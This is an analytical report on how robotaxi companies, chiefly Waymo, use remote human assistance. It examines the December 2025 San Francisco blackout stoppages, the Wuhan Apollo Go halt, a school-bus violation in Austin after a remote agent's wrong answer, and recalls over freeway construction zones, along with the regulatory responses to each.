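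Motional gave a partial answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The company credits the change to better lane changing and avoidance. The lower share doesn't by itself establish that the total number of sessions fell. For example, if there were originally 100 sessions, 90 of them about obstacles, and the other ten stayed the same, a 6% share would mean the total fell to about 11. If the total stayed at 100, sessions about other problems would have risen from ten to 94.

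In a 2021 Reuters report, which Markey cited in his letter, an anonymous former remote operator at Waymo said he had to intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey called the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The two figures may count different things, since a remote worker can help a car without the ADS giving up control. The operator's figure also can't be converted into a rate, because the miles his cars drove and the number of colleagues who shared the work are unknown.

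### Rules for remote staff

When Markey began his inquiry, no federal standard covered the delay, location or qualifications of remote assistants. He wrote that only Florida required remote operators to work in the United States, and that it also required them to hold a driving licence. He cited a 2020 paper, so he may have missed later state laws. California has training requirements, which Zoox says it meets.

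Along with the report, Markey sent NHTSA a letter urging it to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. He also promised a bill setting standards for their location and qualifications, latency and reporting. *Remote assistance operators*, a personal blog post by Donnelly, mentions a proposal that would also limit how many vehicles one person can oversee, but does not name the bill.

A separate federal bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would fund transport and require all "remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" to be physically in the United States or its territories, as Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reports. The House transportation committee approved the large funding bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) has a misleading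 headline, because this was only a committee vote. The staffing rule is part of a framework for commercial vehicles such as trucks, so it would not affect Waymo's robotaxi staff in the Philippines. Among the seven companies, it would mainly affect Aurora, whose assistants already work in Texas and Pennsylvania.

In Washington, DC, a revised bill of 9 November 2026 would let the city's taxi regulator limit the hours of robotaxis' remote operators, set a ratio of operators to vehicles and require a driving licence, according to Rogers (2026) in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. Fox 5 DC reported in *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026) that the bill could open the city to robotaxis by 2028 and that a council committee was due to vote on it on 12 November.

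## San Francisco, December 2025: a power cut and a queue for human help

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights failed across the area, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home. During the power cut, too many robotaxis requested remote assistance at once.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. But a car "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from a remote agent before crossing, according to Waymo's post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were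 and added to the congestion.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals went dark at about noon. The cars had no notable trouble with them until about 5 pm, when requests for human help rose well above their usual level. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo has not explained why the surge came when it did. The sun sets just before five in San Francisco in late December, so darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret. Traffic was also getting worse, and police officers had begun directing it by hand at some junctions.

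### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, confused stops with cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo has not published how many different cars got stuck.

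More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In about 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car, though some of these cars had already parked out of the way.

Waymo warned that the total also includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and that the company could not tell without expert review whether a car had needed help. The total therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how often cars got stuck at dark signals. It also excludes waits of under two minutes and counts a three-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one.

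When the commission asked for the total on 9 January, Waymo withheld it, and the company's representative cited "trade secret" concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the figure three weeks later but has kept the locations and durations of the stops confidential. Smith had already argued that the company should be "much more forthcoming" about such incidents.

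The city's transport agency made its own count of incidents from reports by the public, firefighters and transit staff. Its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several automated vehicles. In seven cases, a Waymo blocked a bus or tram, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency believes it missed many other incidents because its staff had more urgent work. According to a summary in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, the magazine Fast Company found in city records that six Waymos had blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven had blocked a road at Alamo Square.

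Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new bookings does not move a car already waiting at a junction, and cars returning to a depot may have had to cross more junctions where the traffic lights were out.

### How a queue gets out of hand

On average, the number of remote agents busy at any moment is:

agents busy = number of cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

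Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That makes 25 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 25 agents busy. A team of 70, about the number Waymo has on duty, could also handle moments when several requests arrive together.

A power cut can make many cars request help at the same time. If 800 cars each send a request every two minutes, 400 requests arrive per minute. At 60 seconds per request, the fleet needs 400 agents, even though it is now about a quarter of the size. A team of 70 can answer only 70 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 330 in the first minute.

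The queue cannot keep growing at that rate, because a car already waiting doesn't send another request. If each car drives for one minute between requests, the queue levels off at 660 cars, with another 70 getting help and 70 driving. Each car then waits more than nine minutes for one minute of help.

In this example, 70 agents can keep up as long as each car requests help no more than about once every 11 and a half minutes. If requests come even slightly more often for long enough, the queue keeps growing until many cars are standing still. A fleet could therefore keep running for hours, as Waymo's did that afternoon, and then jam quickly.

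Each remedy changes a different part of the calculation:

| Remedy | What it changes | Result in the 800-car example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell cars about the outage, so that each asks only every 20 minutes | Requests per car | 40 agents are enough |
| Cut each answer to 10 seconds | Time per request | 67 agents are enough |
| Take all but 140 cars off the road | Number of cars | 70 agents are enough |
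| Call in more staff | Agents available | Waymo would need 330 extra agents |
| Let a car cross as at a four-way stop if no answer comes within 30 seconds | Whether the car needs an answer | No car waits more than 30 seconds for an agent |

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests for remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars that encounter dark traffic lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can act earlier.

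Marking the region works better than hiring more agents because it helps 8,000 cars as easily as 800, but no human checks the car's decision. Waymo says it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was young. They could matter where a police officer is directing traffic, because a car that treats the junction as a four-way stop might drive into traffic the officer has waved through. Waymo has not published how often an agent told a car not to cross, which could show whether the checks were worth the delay.

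### Too few agents, or a bad connection?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and discussed the stoppages as a case of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff. In its filing, Waymo blamed the volume of requests and did not mention the phone networks.

The published figures suggest that average demand was manageable. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, 70 agents could have handled them all in 100 minutes, and nearly six hours passed between the first dark signals and the suspension. For a backlog to form, the requests must have come in a sharp peak, taken much longer than a minute or come repeatedly from the same cars. Waymo sends each request only to agents certified for that type, so fewer than 70 people may have been able to answer. Poor phone coverage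 could also have slowed the answers.

The best-supported explanation is still that Waymo had too few staff to keep up. Its admission that they fell behind is some evidence for this, because blaming the phone networks would have been more convenient for the company.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the fault lay in how Waymo managed its operations, not in the cars' software. The company had hours of warning before the surge. Jain later said that PG&E's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic, which may explain why Waymo kept operating, but a plan for a blackout should allow for a bad forecast. Missy Cummings, who studies automated vehicles at George Mason University, said regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote assistance, according to a Reuters analysis published in Insurance Journal as *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During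 Crises* (2025).

### Emergency crews on hold

Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One member of staff was on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers had little time for this because they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, about 40% more than usual.

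The fire department recorded three cases in which a Waymo hindered its work:

- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm, crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent robotaxi companies an electronic message to avoid the area. A Waymo nevertheless blocked one of the fire department's units. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

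The substation case does not fit Waymo's explanation well, because it happened more than two and a half hours before the reported surge in requests.

Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue car at 5:46 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service nine minutes later. The city had also needed a text from the mayor on 8 June 2025, after dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without an effective response, so Waymo knew, or should have known, that the hotline could fail.

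Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the outage. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved robotaxis, and suspects there were more.

### The hearing of 2 March 2026

On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo about the outage. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the Department of Emergency Management, complained that emergency crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles, which we do not think is tenable", The Voice of San Francisco reported. She said this could delay help for people in "life and death situations".

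Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at Waymo, replied that the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". He said Waymo had not stopped the service immediately because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. Waymo also told the committee that it had given its hotline staff more training and now ranked operational problems by urgency.

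In response to Carroll's main complaint, Waymo's representatives acknowledged that first responders should be free to concentrate on emergencies. But they would not tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote worker supported, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster, so the city had no date or target to hold Waymo to. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the wait of about 50 minutes with the 30-second limit that he said a new state law would impose.

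The discussion also covered paying other companies' workers, such as DoorDash couriers, to help with stalled cars. Waymo already uses an app to pay tow-truck drivers more than $20 each time they close a door that a passenger has left open, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. Such helpers could be useful on an ordinary day, but in a blackout they would have to get through gridlock to reach the cars.

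### The freeway at Redwood City

Emergency crews were already moving stuck Waymos before the power cut. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* reports at least six cases in which crews took control of a car during an emergency.

On 30 August 2025, a burning car on Interstate 280 near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, started a grass fire that jumped across the freeway and closed it in both directions, according to The Almanac (2025). Highway patrol officers escorted the stranded southbound drivers the wrong way along the freeway, back to an exit. One of the stranded vehicles was a Waymo with one passenger, which at first tried to continue south.

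Waymo's remote team tried to get the car out but failed. An employee then called 911 and asked for officers at the scene to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger. A highway patrol officer drove the car to safety.

More remote agents would not have solved this problem, since staff were already working on it. To leave by itself, the car would have had to follow an officer's instructions that directly conflicted with its map and a basic traffic rule. A remote driver might have been able to drive it out, but Waymo's remote staff could only advise the software. Somebody therefore had to sit in the driver's seat, and only the police were close enough.

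On the day of the San Francisco hearing, Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reported that a Waymo on its way to collect a passenger had stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, and completely blocked an ambulance heading to the shooting. An officer got out of his patrol car and spoke to the company through the Waymo's speaker system. The car took at least a minute to move off into a parking garage, which is a long delay for an ambulance even if it is short for a remote session.

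### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, central China. The police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some cars stopped on elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The police said nobody was injured.

The cars stayed in the traffic lanes, some in the middle lane of a ring road with vehicles passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). One video appeared to show a collision caused by the outage.

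Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure". The phrase could cover a crashed server, a lost network connection or a fault in the driving software. A shortage of remote staff is unlikely to have started the outage, because a queue builds up gradually and would not stop 100 cars at about the same time. The halt looks more like Cruise's loss of contact with its fleet in 2022. If the cars had only lost their connection, Baidu would need to explain why they did not pull over.

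The Chinese government's response was stricter than California's after the San Francisco outage. By late April it had suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding vehicles to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

San Francisco's next mass stoppage began in a traffic jam after the Independence Day fireworks in 2026. More than 100,000 people had come to the waterfront to watch, according to Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026), which cites the New York Times. When the crowd tried to go home, dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some of the cars ran out of power and had to be towed. Some people were stuck behind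 Waymos for more than three hours.

Waymo said the cars' batteries had died in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*. On that account, the trouble began with congestion and the company's planning. Waymo had allowed dozens of electric cars into a crowded area without making sure they all had enough charge to wait out a long jam, and remote agents could not move a car once its battery was flat. There is no public evidence of a network failure or a backlog of requests for help.

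The city shares some of the blame. Heavy traffic and crowds of pedestrians delayed everyone that night, and KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reported public criticism of how officials had planned the event. But the Waymos made the congestion worse. According to KQED, more than 30 of them were stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours.

Lurie, who has generally supported robotaxis, asked the state for tighter rules after the fireworks. The city now uses electronic boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events. US Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district lies just south of San Francisco, proposed a bill on emergency hotlines and training for first responders. Better hotlines would have helped in December 2025 but would have done little for cars with flat batteries.

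Waymo paused its Bay Area service again at about 11 am on 18 November 2026, this time because of a storm. By then, one of its cars had blocked a flooded junction beside the Panhandle park and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

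## Austin, 2025 to 2026: school buses and a wrong answer from a remote assistant

During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars waited in the road because remote agents could not answer them fast enough. About three weeks later, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked for help, and a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. The car then drove past the bus while children were getting on.

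A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because cars kept passing stopped school buses. That recall dealt with a different fault, so the fix could have worked as intended without preventing the January incident.

### Why traffic has to wait

An American school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from the driver's side. All 50 states require other vehicles to stop, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, and Texas law requires them to remain stopped. On a road with no central divide, this includes oncoming traffic.

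The lane beside the bus usually looks clear, but a child may walk out from in front of the bus, which hides them until they are almost in the next lane. Like a row of cones, the bus's lights and stop arm temporarily change the rules on a road that is physically open.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. The car had driven past the front of a school bus, near students getting off, and then along the bus's left side past the stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents were highly likely to have happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week.

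### A courtesy to buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect notice filed with NHTSA on 10 December, traces the problem to an ADS feature designed to keep the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. If the software classifies the car as delaying one of these vehicles, it can move the car on.

Waymo says the feature caused this behaviour only after the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

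A car could therefore recognise the bus, slow down for it and still break the law. Neither the courtesy feature nor the new prediction method was obviously wrong by itself. Testing the new method on scenes with stopped school buses might have exposed the conflict, and Waymo has not explained why its own tests did not.

Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. The first case it links to the defect was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, an internal committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The fix prioritises staying stopped for an active school bus over making way for another vehicle. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles,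 all of which Waymo owned and had already updated.

The company reported no collisions and said the sensors that detect pedestrians had kept working while the cars drove past the buses. These sensors reduce the danger, but they cannot detect a child completely hidden behind a bus.

### The incident of 12 January

Senator Markey's office cited the January case in its report on remote assistance. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the incident partly from video. The board may still revise the account.

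At about 7:55 am, in daylight and clear weather, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, an eastbound left-turn lane and no central divide. An empty Waymo heading east in the left through lane was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed on the Waymo's side of the street, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them apparently driven by people, and there was no crash.

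The NTSB has not published what the agent could see or how long the answer took. It is also not known whether the agent misread the image, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button.

According to Waymo, every affected car had received the fix by then. This car also stayed where it was until a remote agent's answer prompted it to move, which doesn't match the behaviour described in the recall report. If it hadn't consulted the agent, it might have waited for the bus to leave or driven on by itself. A rule requiring remote staff to work in the United States would have made no difference, because the agent was already there.

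### How a human check can fail

The agent may have had a poor view. At least one lane separated the Waymo from the bus, and cars passing in that lane could have briefly hidden the stop arms. A still image taken between flashes can also make a flashing lamp look unlit. An agent who joins after the car has stopped hasn't seen the bus pull up and extend its stop arms. A remote worker in Chandler might similarly have missed how the cones were arranged at the previous junction.

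The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the error because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Waymo has not disclosed whether the agent could also have answered "I can't tell". *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that experts emphasised that an operator should first connect to the vehicle and assess the situation. An agent can answer a yes/no question about one object at a glance, without noticing children at the kerb. To answer whether the car could lawfully proceed, the agent would have had to look at more of the scene.

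Time pressure is another possible cause, though there is no evidence that this agent felt rushed. Waymo says its agents answer within seconds on average, and a car waiting in a traffic lane gives them a reason to hurry. But a fast answer had little value here, because the car was empty and the bus would probably have left soon.

The agent may also have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the bus's signals were off. Habit may make agents less careful too. If most prompts of this kind concern parked buses with their lights off, agents will usually be right to answer "No" and may look less closely at the next bus.

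Software can also rely too heavily on the human, and some kinds of advice are harder to check. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors before driving it. But *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes another form of remote assistance, in which the operator corrects the car's model of its surroundings, for example by removing a false detection. This changes the information that the car's own checks depend on. If Waymo's software treated the "No" in this way, it would no longer have counted the bus as a reason to wait, and the road ahead was otherwise clear.

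Waymo says its software can reject a remote agent's suggestions, but in Austin the software accepted a wrong answer even though the school bus stop arms were still out.

A car could reasonably require stronger evidence before driving on than before staying put. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car estimates from its sensors a 90% chance that a school bus's signals are on, and that remote agents answer this question correctly 99% of the time. After an agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are on falls to about 8%. The agent is probably right, but 8% is far too high when children may be crossing and waiting takes a minute or so. A second, independent "No" would lower the chance to about 0.1%, but two agents looking at the same poor image could easily make the same mistake.

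The car could not wait indefinitely whenever the situation was unclear. Buses also park with their signals off, sometimes for a long time, and a car that never passed them would block traffic in the way San Francisco had complained about.

Laboratory experiments are little help in estimating how often remote assistants make such mistakes. In one of the more relevant studies, *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants assisted automated vehicles at road works, handling requests from up to four vehicles at once. Each participant used all three methods being compared (planning a path, guiding the car's trajectory and setting waypoints), so differences in personal skill distort the comparison less than they would between separate groups.

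This design works for comparing methods, but a study this small could easily miss rare errors. If each participant had handled 12 requests (an invented number) without a mistake, the true error rate could still be about 1%, which would be too high for a question about a school bus. Waymo's unpublished records of its agents' errors would be a much better source.

### Violations before and after the fix

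The Austin Independent School District counts violations using cameras on its buses. Software flags possible violations, and staff at a contractor, Bus Patrol, discard those that do not seem to meet the legal definition. The district's police then decide whether to issue a citation, as their assistant chief explained in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. These checks make false accusations fairly unlikely, although the district will miss violations its cameras do not capture.

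| Date | Waymo violations counted since August 2025 | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 12 | In development |
| 14 November 2025 | 19 | Installed in some cars |
| 5 December 2025 | 20 | Installed in all affected cars, according to Waymo |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Installed in all affected cars, according to Waymo |

The October figure comes from NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and the January one comes from School Transportation News.

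In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, Austin ISD complained that Waymo had committed 19 school-bus violations, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. In one incident, the district said, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just passed in front of it was still crossing the road.

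The five late violations are weak evidence that the fix failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. The district had recorded all five by 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November.

The violation of 1 December is harder to explain. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. There were four more violations by mid-January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a later one on 25 March, again while children were boarding.

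The district counted five violations in the roughly eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. About three of those weeks were school holidays, so the rate was roughly one per school week, compared with 1.5 before. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a count this low about one time in five, so these figures cannot show whether the fix helped.

The recall report gives a reason to expect further violations. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, and some of those may have come from Atlanta, so the total leaves out at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations, perhaps because they had other causes. Fox 7 reported that the violations began in the first week of classes in August, about a month before Waymo widely installed the faulty release. Waymo's engineers had also been investigating "increased rates" of such events, which implies that its cars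 were already passing some buses.

The district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm on school days. In late November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked whether the company had done so or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo was still driving in Austin during those hours on 12 January, when the incident occurred at 7:55 am. A pause would have prevented it, but would also have removed the service during the morning and evening peaks.

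### Waymo's defence

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged that a software issue contributed to the incidents. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), he said the company believed its November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". He also said that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did.

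Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Some of the security videos show them doing so alongside Waymos (Education Week, 2026), and the January incident is another example. Comparing human drivers with Waymos requires knowing how many stopped buses each group meets, and Waymo has not published that figure for its cars. The pedestrian figure covers all driving, so it is only indirect evidence about school buses. No Waymo had hit a child in the Austin bus incidents by March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

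Vishay Nihalani, a product director at Waymo, told Good Morning America that people should not "expect perfection". He added that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars also had to follow the rules. His defence was more modest than Peña's and fits better with the violations that continued after the fix.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and replaces the investigation that began in October 2025. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy date, and it will now investigate their causes (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

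The total is confidential. NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, far fewer than the district had counted, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based partly on the filing. The reason for the gap is unclear.

The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. Waymo finished installing it about 13 weeks into Austin's school year. If NHTSA counted incidents until the end of May, roughly another 23 school weeks, the weekly rate could have dropped by 40% and most incidents would still have come after the fix. But NHTSA described "a large number of reported incidents" overall. If most of those came after the fix, Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses fairly often.

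In response to the query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If correct, this is encouraging, especially since the new school year had started more than two months earlier. But the period also includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation. Waymo received none for its first known case of the defect, in September 2025.

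If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it could press Waymo for a new or wider recall. The NTSB cannot order one, but it intends to issue safety recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. He had already concluded that the December recall did not fully solve the problem. Waymo also had difficulties after a recall unrelated to school buses. It recalled its cars over ramp closures and construction zones, then filed another recall five months later, on 19 November 2026, over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

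## Freeway road works and police traffic control, April to November 2026

Waymo's cars began using freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. According to CBS News, the company added Miami in May 2026 and Austin that September. In some ways a freeway is simpler than a city street, because it has no traffic lights and hardly any pedestrians. But at 65 mph a car covers 95 feet (29 metres) every second, leaving little time to detect a closed lane.

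Between April and November 2026, Waymo told NHTSA about at least 24 cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes and ramps. Fifteen happened on three days, probably because several cars with the same software met the same road works. The spring cases come from Waymo's defect notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company amended on 2 July. The autumn figures come from two consistent summaries of a later notice: Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

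| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp-closure signs and enters a work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the Phoenix cases and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo reviews the Bay Area cases and restricts freeway driving again |
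| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, 26E035 |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo's cars begin to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane entries |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recalls 26E086 (closed lanes) and 26E087 (officers directing traffic) |

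### Two ways into a closed road

The six Phoenix cars drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into construction zones that crews had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Waymo did not specify in its notice where the restrictions applied or when they ended.

The seven Bay Area cars entered a closed lane in a different way, by driving between the cones that separated it from the open lane beside it. The April changes therefore either did not apply to those roads or did not address this kind of entry. Waymo paused freeway rides in all four areas where it then offered them.

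Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on the recall a week later. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the regulator's acknowledgement letter, dates the original notice to 12 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles that had Waymo's fifth-generation ADS and could drive on freeways without a human driver.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). He told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up". Police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. One frightened passenger's account cannot establish what the software was doing, but a car might speed up if it found an empty lane and did not recognise why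 it was empty.

### Room between the cones

Road crews close a freeway lane with a diagonal row of cones, called a taper, which gradually narrows the lane until all traffic has merged. A straight row of cones then separates the closed lane from the open one.

The distances are much longer than on a city street. For example, if the taper's length in feet is the lane width in feet multiplied by the road's speed in mph, a 12-foot lane on a 65 mph road needs a taper of 780 feet (238 metres). In this example, the cones stand 65 feet apart along the taper and 130 feet apart beyond it, though real closures vary.

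In this taper, each cone stands only one foot further across the lane than the one before. A seven-foot-wide car that continued straight would hit about seven cones. To pass through a single gap, it would have to swerve violently, moving six feet sideways in about half a second. Merging therefore makes sense here even for a planner that treats the cones only as obstacles.

Beyond the taper, the gaps between cones are much easier to drive through. Each is long enough for eight cars parked nose to tail, and a car at 65 mph passes it in about 1.4 seconds. A 16-foot car moving over from the open lane has about 1.2 seconds to get its full width across the line of cones. On a smooth path, the whole lane change would take a little under four seconds, which is brisk but fairly normal. At 45 mph, it could take five and a half seconds. A car can avoid every cone and still end up among the workers,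 and the seven Bay Area cars entered between cones in much this way.

The spacing also makes it harder to recognise the cones as a row. A grouping rule that suits cones 10 metres apart on a city street would treat cones 40 metres apart as unrelated objects, and missing one cone would leave a 260-foot (79-metre) gap.

A car might enter a closed ramp by following its planned path, without changing lanes. This can happen if its map and route both include the ramp and the crew has marked the closure mainly with signs or left an opening for its own trucks.

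### Recognition and priority

Waymo told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It attributed the Phoenix entries to the failure to recognise the zone. It gave both causes for the seven Bay Area cars, but did not say how many cars each one affected.

A car that fails to recognise a closure can drive into it on a quiet road with no other traffic. The lane markings are still there, the map shows the lane as open, and nothing blocks it for hundreds of feet. The closed lane may even look better than the open one, because crews have cleared it of traffic.

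The priority fault requires a second hazard, such as a truck cutting in ahead or traffic braking suddenly where lanes merge. The software may detect signs that the neighbouring lane is closed but still rank entering it as the lesser danger. Waymo has not disclosed which hazards its cars were avoiding. Slade's account mentions merging lanes, which is consistent with this fault but also with a car misreading the layout.

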